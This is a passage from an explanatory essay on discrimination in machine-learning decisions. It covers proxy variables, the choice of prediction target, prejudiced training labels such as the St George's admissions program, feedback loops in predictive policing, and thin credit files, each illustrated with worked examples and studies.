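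With a cut-off of 0.5, these new scores change no decisions. The gap is still 30 points, because the certificate predicts hiring within each group and group A has more certificates. A supporter of anticlassification can accept this result, since the remaining gap comes from the certificate itself. People who object to using relevant features that disadvantage a group will not accept it.

The repair can matter more in practice. Pope and Sydnor tried it on data from a US government system that profiles unemployed workers, and reported that it could eliminate proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning contentious features outright. Yang and Dobbie found that nearly all the commonly used pretrial risk scores had substantial proxy effects, even though all of them exclude race. They tested two repairs on records from New York City, where judges decide whether to detain defendants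 before trial. One averages out race much as Pope and Sydnor's does, and the other estimates the model on white defendants alone and applies it to everybody. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

The method needs comparable people in each group. If nobody in group B had held a certificate, the records could not show how the firm treated such people, and the model would have to extrapolate the 60 percent in the table. *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) shows that using consumer data to choose which restaurants to inspect for food safety can disproportionately harm Asian establishments, and that Pope and Sydnor's repair may be of limited help when the groups' features are distributed very differently. In that study, common machine-learning techniques made the extrapolation worse.

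### Using the group only in training

Other researchers wanted to narrow the selection-rate gap itself without giving the finished model each person's group. In what Lipton and colleagues call a disparate learning process, the training program uses that information to look for weights that fit the labels while keeping the groups' selection rates close. In theory, this avoids both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

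Lipton and colleagues used an absurd example to show how equalising hiring rates can go wrong. They simulated 2,000 job applicants and an employer that had hired on work experience alone. The women averaged about five years of experience and the men 11, and the women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between the sexes nearly succeeded, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected some women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and hired some men with too little experience because theirs was long.

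The results were similar for the real applications to the master's programme. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on these labels admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. Training with the constraint raised this to 77.6 percent, the highest the method could reach but still short of four-fifths. The constraint also turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other features resembled men's.

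The alternative is to use group membership openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that this is the most accurate way to reduce the gap to a given size, if the scores are accurate. Narrowing a gap with the least loss of accuracy means accepting the highest-scoring people rejected from the disadvantaged group and rejecting the lowest-scoring people accepted from the other, which amounts to moving two cut-offs. A blind model has to predict who belongs to which group, and some of its predictions are wrong. For the master's applicants, separate cut-offs brought the ratio to roughly 100 percent and lowered accuracy by less than one percent compared with the constrained model.

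The researchers repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's. The last column gives the percentage that separate cut-offs achieved at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Prediction (protected group) | No constraint | Group used only in training | Separate cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
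| Income above $50,000 (women) | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Customer subscribes (married people) | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit-card default (women) | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaves (married people) | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaves (married people) | 49 | 84 | 100 |

In the credit-card data, the constrained model did worse on both measures, with accuracy falling from 82 to 74 percent. Lipton and colleagues tried only one constrained method, which uses an approximation, so a better one might come closer to the results in the last column. But they proved that no such method could beat accurate separate cut-offs at the same selection rates.

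Supporters of anticlassification would reject separate cut-offs, which the law also restricts, but the constrained models are not much better by their standard. The hair-length model satisfies a ban on using the group column, yet it sorts people by how female they look. If the features revealed sex perfectly, a sufficiently flexible model of this kind could reproduce any rule that used sex directly. Lipton and colleagues also noticed that an analyst using the method benefits from adding features that predict group membership and nothing else. Masking uses the same technique, although the aim here is to help.

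It may also give people bad incentives. The 2020 paper *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* points out that such a model would favour applicants in fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who had chosen the male-dominated field would therefore be at a disadvantage.

### Whether an imperfect ban is worth keeping

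Extending the ban to features correlated with race still leaves differences between groups. Gillis and Spiess built a simulated lender from 1990 mortgage applications in Boston, with about 50 features for each borrower. They trained a model on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict default for 2,000 others. Dropping race left most of the differences in predicted default between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers in place, as expected, because race had no effect on default in their simulation beyond the other features. When they also dropped the ten features most closely correlated with race, the differences shrank but persisted.

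A ban on using group membership can do harm when a feature measures one group badly. Gillis and Spiess give the example of credit scores that treat loans from finance companies less favourably than loans from banks. If minority borrowers rely more on finance companies, the scores may understate how reliable those borrowers are. A lender that knew each borrower's race could give the score less weight for minority borrowers, but a lender that doesn't know race has to use the same weight for everyone.

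Defenders can accept all this and still want to ban the direct use of race, since many laws are worth having even though some people evade them. Under a ban, a lender who wants to discriminate by race has to infer it from other data, which takes effort, introduces mistakes and may leave a component in the program for an investigator to find. Allowing lenders to use race would remove those obstacles for hostile lenders as well as well-meaning ones, and the law would then depend on telling them apart. This is a good argument for forbidding direct use, but it doesn't show that a model is fair because it complies.

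The US housing department came close to doing that in 2019, when it proposed to shield lenders and landlords from disparate-impact claims if their models predicted well and did not rely on close proxies for protected groups. Xiang recounts that the department dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to address algorithms directly. Machine-learning researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and Xiang says they widely regard it as naive.

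Some lawyers would limit proxies instead. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (2025), Frank Fagan suggests that lawmakers develop caps on proxy power as courts learn more about what particular variables reveal. Prince and Schwarcz list several options, including models, such as Pope and Sydnor's, that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect features, and a duty to collect and disclose data on people's membership in protected groups.

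That duty requires knowing who belongs to which group, even though its supporters worry about group-based sorting, because nobody can measure a proxy without that information. Xiang reports that fear of liability has discouraged firms from measuring bias, and that analysts outside a few regulated fields rarely have the data to do it. A firm can withhold group membership from the people and programs making decisions while giving it to auditors. The idea is older than machine learning. According to Just Tech's *Race and Data at the United States Employment Service*, when that agency computerised, its staff argued less about whether to record race than about who should have access to the records. In the end the data became a tool for managers, and frontline staff and clients lost power.

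## The view that the wrong is avoidable error: what is predicted and whose judgments are learned

An employer could withhold group membership from its model, check every proxy and still turn away capable people from group B because it had trained the model to predict the wrong thing. Many critics of data mining consider this the main problem. They object that somebody who could do the job, or who needed the treatment, lost out through a mistake that a more careful analyst would have avoided. They need not object to recording race or sex, since comparing the groups may be the only way to find the mistake. Choosing a poor target variable and training on labels that record somebody's prejudice, two of the mechanisms in Barocas and Selbst's essay, fit this view especially well.

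### What to predict

The hypothetical employer can use its staff records to see how much the choice of target matters. Suppose it calculates what share of employees in each group would count as good under three definitions that Barocas and Selbst mention as options.

| Definition of a good employee | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly sales above a set figure | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
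| Top grade in the annual review | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Still with the firm after two years | 60% | 36% | 0.60 |

If applicants resemble the staff and the firm can predict each outcome perfectly, a model that selects future high sellers would satisfy the four-fifths rule. Equally accurate models that select people who will get top grades or people who will stay would fail it.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give several reasons why targets differ in this way. One group may have more of the quality being predicted. If people in group B live further from the shop, they may really leave sooner, and an employer that spends a lot on training has a legitimate reason to care about that. The firm may also measure the quality less accurately for one group, as when supervisors give group B lower grades for the same work. The features may also predict some targets less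 well for one group, which then suffers more of the errors.

Only part of this is avoidable error. If high sales would have served the firm as well as long tenure, choosing tenure harmed group B needlessly. But if the firm loses a lot of money whenever somebody leaves, the gap in tenure is closer to what Barocas called sharper discernment.

Sometimes critics object to the aim itself. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which US universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A college that charges $20,000 a year can give one poor student a full scholarship, or it can take $5,000 off the bill of four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four pay $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total over four years. Even with flawless predictions, the college would still be moving aid from poor students to rich ones. One writer they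 quote thought the results would have been different if the college had looked for the most diverse group of students likely to reach a given graduation rate. That complaint is reasonable, but it is a stretch to call the college's choice an error. The charge of error is strongest when the target fails the institution's own purpose, and this college got what it wanted.

### Why the usual test misses prejudiced labels

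Annual review grades and past hiring decisions are human judgments. In their testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst imagined an employer that had consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may learn to reject such graduates too. Another employer might have given its disabled workers lower ratings than others who performed no better, and a model would be trained on those ratings as if they were accurate.

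Testing a model against such labels cannot reveal the prejudice in them, even if the test uses new cases. Analysts routinely hold back some records to check whether a model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. But if the hypothetical firm trained a model on 160 of its 200 hiring records and tested it on the other 40, the same managers would have made the decisions in both sets.

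The test can even count against a fairer model. In the earlier case, where half of each group could do the job, an ideal judge who accepted exactly those people would agree with the firm's verdicts on 80 people in group A and 70 in group B, or 75 percent of the total. The crude certificate model also agrees with 75 percent of the verdicts. An analyst with only the firm's records could not tell that the judge was better than the certificate model, and would prefer a model that copied the managers to either.

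Arrest records raise the same difficulty. Passi and Barocas point out that police and courts often use arrests as a stand-in for crime, although arrests reflect crime in a racially biased way. If 10 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police catch 60 percent of the offenders in one and 30 percent in the other, the records will show arrest rates of 6 percent and 3 percent. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and further arrest records will confirm the prediction.

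Correcting the labels is hard because, as Barocas notes in another set of slides, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, it requires knowing what an unprejudiced assessor would have decided. The people accepted and rejected may differ in more than their group, so the analyst cannot attribute the whole gap in acceptance rates to prejudice. It is even harder to say how a rejected person would have performed in a workplace that treated them fairly. Researchers have built algorithms that alter the labels or give some examples more weight, but using them still requires an answer to these questions.

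### St George's

An early case of the problem comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to screen applications in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone, and about 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer. Most of the selection therefore happened at the stage Franglen wanted to automate. He hoped to save time and make the assessments more consistent.

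Franglen was one of the assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate them, and kept adjusting the rules. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Both the program and the human assessors screened that year's applicants, and the close match convinced administrators that they could do without the assessors. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. Franglen tuned the rules by hand, and a modern program would fit its weights automatically, but in both cases the labels are the panel's judgments.

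The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, and women lost three points on average. These deductions probably helped the program pass its test. If the panel had been marking such applicants down, a version without the deductions would have matched the panel less closely. The figure of 90 to 95 percent therefore partly measured how well Franglen had reproduced his colleagues' discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias.

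Some staff grew concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and an internal review showed that names and birthplaces affected the score. Franglen replied that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law.

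The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. That is 3 percent of applicants, but the school interviewed only about a quarter of them, so it amounts to one lost interview for roughly every eight held. Poor English could not explain the deductions because, as Lowry and Macpherson noted, everyone who applied on the standard form would have had a good command of the language.

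Comparing the student body with those of other schools would not have revealed any of this. About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it suggested that human assessors at other schools might have been discriminating more. Those assessors had not written their deductions down. To find out, someone would have needed each group's share of applicants as well as of students, and nobody was collecting that. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national form.

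It also criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report it. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalled that after he spoke up, most colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. The school avoided a formal notice and offered places to three people it had rejected.

Supporters of anticlassification can also cite this case in support of their view, because the program inferred race and deducted points for it. They would have wanted the school to remove the deductions. That would have helped, but Franglen had fitted the rest of the rules to the same panel's gradings. If the panel had also undervalued, say, the schools that many minority applicants attended, the program would have continued to undervalue those schools.

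### When clicks are the labels

Labels can also come from people who don't know they are training a system. In a 2013 study, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for Black-sounding names were more likely than searches for white-sounding names to bring up advertisements for arrest records. Barocas and Selbst report that the advertisers had not targeted Black-sounding names. They trace the likely cause to Google's ranking of advertisements, which depended partly on how likely users were to click. Each time somebody saw an advertisement, the system gained an example labeled by whether that person clicked.

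A small difference in how often people click on ads can become a large difference in which ads people see. For example, an advertiser might supply two versions of its text, only one of which mentions an arrest, and the system might show each version 1,000 times next to each kind of name.

| Clicks per 1,000 showings | Mentions an arrest | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-sounding names | 12 | 10 |
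| White-sounding names | 10 | 12 |

A system that promotes whichever version gets more clicks will then mostly show the arrest version next to Black-sounding names and the neutral one next to white-sounding names. At most two users in a thousand behaved differently, but nearly everyone who searches for a Black-sounding name now sees a suggestion that the person has a criminal record.

Sweeney offered this as a possible explanation. Outsiders did not fully know how Google calculated its rankings, so her study is better evidence of the disparity than of its cause. The harm could easily extend to hiring, since employers look applicants up online. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that an employer who rejected someone because of such an advertisement would find the decision hard to justify if a criminal record had no bearing on the job.

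They thought the same thing could happen on a recruitment site. If LinkedIn based its recommendations on which candidates employers had shown interest in, and employers tended to pass over a protected group, the site would learn to recommend members of that group less often.

Unlike the gradings at St George's, these labels accurately record what users clicked on and which candidates employers preferred, so a more careful record of clicks would change nothing. The mistake, if it is one, is to predict clicks that partly express prejudice. An advertising business has an obvious reason to predict clicks, which makes the error harder to call avoidable than a medical school's failure to find the best students.

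### Cost in place of need

A prediction target can be wrong for an institution's own purposes even when the records are accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It was typical of the industry and affected millions of patients. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care.

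Cost is a flawed measure of need because it also depends on how easily a patient can get care, and the United States spends less on Black patients. It is still a tempting stand-in because sick people generally cost more than healthy ones, and health systems already record costs in dollars. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of care a year for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient who has more trouble getting treatment. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five will both cost $20,000, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score. If extra help starts at $20,000, a Black patient must have five illnesses to qualify, while a white patient needs only four.

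Testing that model against later bills would have revealed no fault. The researchers instead compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, these patients should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The comparison was possible because the researchers had a measure of health that the developer had not trained the model to predict. St George's had no such second measure for the applicants it rejected.

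Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. By that estimate, the score was excluding more than half of the Black patients who should have received help. They calculated the higher figure by assuming that selection at the cut-off followed illness, not by running a new model.

When the researchers trained a model to predict patients' active chronic conditions instead of total cost, more of the patients it ranked as highest-risk were Black. They also worked with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, and it greatly reduced the disparity. Neither change required giving the model each patient's race or setting a separate cut-off for each group.

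This is probably the best example for the view that the wrong is avoidable error. The health systems wanted to help sick people, the score missed some of the sickest, and the records already contained a better target to predict. Supporters of anticlassification had little to object to in either the original score or the repair.

### How a team settles on a target

Passi and Barocas studied why people don't choose better targets when these are readily available, at a large American company they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these leads to dealers. Its managers wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

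The team redefined quality several times:

1. People in the business had different ideas of a good lead, including a high salary or a wish for a car that the dealer had in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and took this to mean a person whom the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving finance, so the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
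3. Credit scores matter a great deal to approval. CarCorp could not get exact scores without people's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The team decided to predict the ranges for everyone else.
4. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. A good lead was now anyone with a score above 500.

The last version was also easier to compute, because it replaced many overlapping ranges with two classes. But many leads had a recorded range of 476 to 525, which spans the boundary between those classes, and the models did little better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help, the team decided against buying more data, and the company halted the project.

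Each step made sense given the data available, and Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely considered ethics explicitly when working out a formulation. Yet the steps changed who counted as a good lead. Someone with a score of 480 whom one lenient dealer would have accepted is a good lead under the second definition but a bad one under the fourth. Had the model worked, an auditor who saw only the finished version would have checked how well it separated people at 500, without knowing that the team had once meant to find each person a willing dealer.

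This is one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas observed similar dynamics in several other projects there. It suggests that developers often choose a target because it is convenient. Cost was also a convenient target for the developer of the health score. But CarCorp's team had considered a better target and could not get the data for it, so its choice was less clearly avoidable.

### Comparing the alternatives beforehand

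A defender of CarCorp or the health score could reply that any target is a compromise, because nobody records need, suitability or quality directly. Chronic illness may be a better measure of need than cost, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Every alternative favours somebody, and an analyst who picks a target after seeing which group gains from it is arguably redistributing jobs or treatment and calling it error correction.

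Barocas and Selbst accept that definitions of "good" are subjective, but draw a different conclusion. They told the EEOC that employers can avoid the harm only if they predict at the very start how each definition will affect protected groups. An employer can do this without a perfect target, as long as it has at least two that would serve it about equally well and can choose the one with the smaller gap between groups. Barocas adds in his slides that having to write the goal down gives people an opportunity to argue about it, which they don't have when the goal is a manager's private idea of a good recruit.

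Nassau County, New York, made a comparison of this kind when hiring police officers. One of its written exams in the 1970s screened out over 90 percent of Black applicants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Nassau County Police Department*. In 1994 the county gave 25,000 applicants a new exam with 25 sections. *Reverse discrimination* (2010), a post on a public personnel law blog, recounts that experts then checked each section for adverse impact on minority candidates and for how closely it related to the job. The county counted only nine sections towards the score.

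In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), William Hayden and 67 other white, Latino and female applicants argued that the county necessarily discriminated against them by using an exam designed to limit the impact on minority candidates. A federal appeals court ruled for the county. According to Zhang's (2010) summary, the exam did take race into account, but the county administered and scored it in a wholly race-neutral way. Every candidate faced the same questions and scoring, whereas an employer that set a lower cut-off for group B would hold candidates to different standards.

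A court might be less accommodating today, because Nassau chose its nine sections after the applicants had sat the exam, and ten years later *Ricci* went against New Haven for throwing out its firefighters' results. A firm that trains a model can make the comparison earlier than Nassau did, by trying several targets on old records before it scores any new applicants.

Soon after a court approved the exam in 1995, the Justice Department began encouraging other police forces to consider versions of it. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, writing in 1996, thought that the designers had given up too much of the exam's ability to identify capable officers in order to narrow the racial gap. Settling that dispute would require a trustworthy measure of how good an officer is, and choosing that measure raises the original problem again. For example, if the county had judged each section of the exam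 by how well it predicted supervisors' ratings, prejudiced supervisors could have made a poor section look good.

A partial solution is to check a target against several outcomes instead of looking for one correct measure. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends borrowing tests of validity from the social sciences, such as whether a proposed target predicts other, related outcomes. An employer could check whether workers with higher supervisor ratings also sell more, and whether the relationship is the same in both groups. If people in group B sell more than people in group A with the same rating, the ratings probably undervalue group B. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same when they compared the health of patients with equal scores. The check is less useful when prejudice affects every available outcome, as it would if managers also gave group A the best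 customers.

Even a well-chosen target governs only one stage of a decision. Newsday found that only 36 of 2,508 Black applicants became officers in Nassau in the six years after a later exam, in 2012. Candidates also had to pass fitness tests, psychological screening, medical evaluations and background reviews. At each of these stages, Nassau, neighbouring Suffolk County or both disqualified minority applicants at higher rates than white ones.

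## The view that the wrong is avoidable error: who is recorded and in how much detail

Even when the target variable is well chosen and the labels are accurate, the records can barely include some people, or include them mostly because someone was monitoring them. Records can also lack the details that would distinguish a capable person from an unsuitable one. A model built on such records makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Critics who see the wrong as avoidable error usually ask for better data. They are often right, but collecting it costs money and requires recording more about people.

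### Too few records, or too many

Sampling bias arises when records over-represent some people or places. Street Bump, the Boston app in Crawford's example, uses a phone's motion sensor to detect jolts and sends their locations to the city. Suppose two districts have 100 potholes each, and phones detect 80 in the richer one and 40 in the poorer one. If the city assigns repair crews in proportion to reports, the richer district gets twice as many crews for the same damage. Barocas added that the city might also use the data to predict future road problems, and those predictions would reproduce the gap.

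Each of those reports is accurate, so checking them one by one would not show how many potholes the phones missed. The city could find that out by inspecting a sample of streets itself. If the inspectors learned that phones detect 80 percent of potholes in one district and 40 percent in the other, dividing each district's number of reports by its share would give the correct figure of 100 potholes in each.

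The pothole problem also partly limits itself, because phones stop reporting a hole once a crew has filled it. Police patrols can have the opposite effect. An officer who finds an offence adds a record, and in the loop that Schultz criticized, the added records attract more patrols.

There is good evidence that police records depend on what officers look for. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes research on New York, where police began pursuing minor offences aggressively in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests by the public housing unit rose from zero to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. Changes in marijuana use are unlikely to explain both the twentyfold rise and the shift from the subway to public housing. Records can shrink for the same reason. *After 23 Years of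 Oversight, Oakland’s Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) reports that stops of Black civilians in Oakland fell by 43 percent after the police adopted new policies and training.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what a forecasting program would do with skewed records. They chose drug crime in Oakland because a national health survey measures drug use independently of the police. They applied the survey's results to a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

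The researchers then ran an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest sellers of such software, had published. It treats crimes rather like earthquakes, which tend to cause aftershocks nearby. The predicted crime rate in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's background rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime. The values of θ and ω determine how much each crime adds to the forecast and how quickly its effect fades. Nothing in the formula refers to race. Yet in a simulation of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

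That disparity came from the old records alone. To add the feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the program sent them, and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. The program then rated it increasingly likely that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. The company left it out because drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers", according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair defense of the product, but it concedes that selective enforcement can skew the records. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked, Lum replied that the researchers had chosen drug crime because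 an independent measure of it existed, and that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same data.

Other critics pointed out that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Her answer leaves some uncertainty, but a gap of 200 to one seems too large to be explained by people travelling to use drugs. A more important limitation, noted by The Markup (2021), is that the study used none of the predictions that police forces had received.

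### Why the loop can run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, simplified the process enough to prove what would happen. In their model, one officer patrols two areas, which I will call the north and the south. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in the north and a black ball for each one in the south. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

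If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run division of patrols depends on chance and on the starting records. If the records start with one crime in each area, every division is equally likely, so the north could end up with 90 percent of the patrols by chance. If the crime rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. For example, if the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to the north and 11 percent of visits to the south, the south's share eventually approaches 100 percent.

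To see why, let n be the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate. The chance that the next new ball belongs to the north is

n(north) λ(north) / [n(north) λ(north) + n(south) λ(south)]

To learn the true ratio of crime, the program would need the same expression without the n's. The n's appear because officers find more crime in areas they visit more often.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards each discovered crime with a probability equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose the officer has spent 900 days in the north and 100 in the south, and found a crime on one day in ten in both. The records show 90 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. Discarding 90 percent of the north's records and 10 percent of the south's leaves nine for each, which reflects the equal crime rates. But this discards 82 of the 100 records, so a department with little data would get unsteady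 forecasts. Giving each record less weight where patrols are more frequent would make the same correction without deleting any.

The researchers tried the correction on two areas of Oakland that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. It ended up with all of them when the correction was left out, and with about the right share when it was applied. Filtering the data in the same way before giving them to PredPol's algorithm also moved its forecasts towards the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

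Real programs also learn from crimes that residents report, which reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. The remaining error can be small. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, if accurate reports have half the weight, the south gets about 54 percent of patrols by the paper's formula, when it should get 52. The drastic result therefore applies mainly to programs that learn from crimes officers discover, such as drug offences.

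Residents' reports are skewed as well. Isaac cites a study of US victim surveys from 1973 to 2005, in which victims reported only 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 percent of property crimes, and non-white victims were less likely to report than white ones. Police conduct can also change how often people call. Another study he cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. The correction filters only the crimes that officers discover, so it can't replace calls that nobody made. Ensign and colleagues warned that it might fail if reports did not follow the true crime rate.

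### Compared with policing without the software

A police chief who gave up forecasting software would probably still use old crime records to assign patrols. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, therefore compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older method that maps where past crimes cluster. They replayed Baltimore's crime records for 300 days from the start of 2019 in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the program learned from residents' reports.

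PredPol did better on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in six it came closest to giving Black and white neighbourhoods the same amount of policing relative to their crime. But its distribution of officers among neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for a map of the previous month's crimes and three for a map based on a longer history. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear in a longer simulation.

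The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when they used all recorded crimes. Oakland's pattern may therefore not hold everywhere. However, Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols deter nobody. Their simulation isolates the feedback but can't measure how biased Baltimore's records were to begin with.

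The Markup recounts that PredPol's founders had run a trial in Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. The trial compared arrests on different days and did not follow the effects of feedback over a long period. Still, the trial and the Baltimore results suggest that returning to human analysts would not solve the problem if they relied on the same records.

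### When the features are too coarse

A sample can represent every group in proportion and still lead to many more mistakes about one of them. Suppose an employer has records on 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the only feature recorded is whether each person holds a credential.

| | Good workers | Others | Share who are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, credential | 360 | 90 | 80% |
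| Group A, no credential | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Group B, credential | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Group B, no credential | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Perhaps many capable people in group B could not afford the course. In the two groups combined, 80 percent of credential holders are good workers, compared with about 25 percent of people without one (130 of 530). A model trained on the combined data, with a cut-off of 0.5, accepts only the holders. It rejects 90 of the 450 good workers in group A, or 20 percent, and 40 of the 56 in group B, or 71 percent.

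Group B has the higher base rate, 56 percent against 50, yet the model accepts 20 percent of group B and 50 percent of group A. The employer might never notice, because exactly 80 percent of the people it hires from each group are good workers, and it does not see how the applicants it rejected would have done.

Collecting ten times as many records of the same kind would leave the scores unchanged. Giving the two groups equal weight in training would raise the score of someone without the credential only to about 38 percent. Even adding group membership as an input would not help much, because half the people in group B without a credential are good workers and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other half.

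A more informative feature would help. Suppose the employer gives everyone without the credential a practical test, which 90 percent of good workers pass and 10 percent of the others do. In group A, 81 good workers and 36 others pass. In group B, 36 good workers and 4 others pass. Across both groups, about 75 percent of those who pass are good workers, so the model now accepts everyone who passes.

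| | Credential only | Credential or test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers missed in group A | 20% | 2% |
| Good workers missed in group B | 71% | 7% |
| Share of group A accepted | 50% | 63% |
| Share of group B accepted | 20% | 60% |

The selection-rate gap falls from 30 points to 3 without the employer lowering its standard for anyone. The model still misses a larger share of group B's good workers because more of them have to rely on an imperfect test.

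Barocas and Selbst's 2016 essay connects coarse features with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, typically ones where minorities lived. An address doesn't show how neighbours differ in income, savings or past repayments. Racial hostility played a large part in redlining in the United States, but a lender could also defend it as a way to save money, since it could look up an address for free instead of paying to assess each household properly.

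### Thin credit files

Credit scores provide some of the best evidence on how much missing detail matters. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied credit files on 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They measured a score's accuracy by how reliably it ranked people who would repay above people who would default, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random.

Such comparisons are difficult because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson addressed this by checking whether mortgage applicants, including the rejected ones, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, within two years. By this test, a widely used credit score was 7 percent less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

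To find out why, they trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 features. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight made almost no difference to the accuracy gap. The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The accuracy measure was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in file length, past defaults and loan mix explained between 46 and 53 percent of the accuracy gap, depending on the group.

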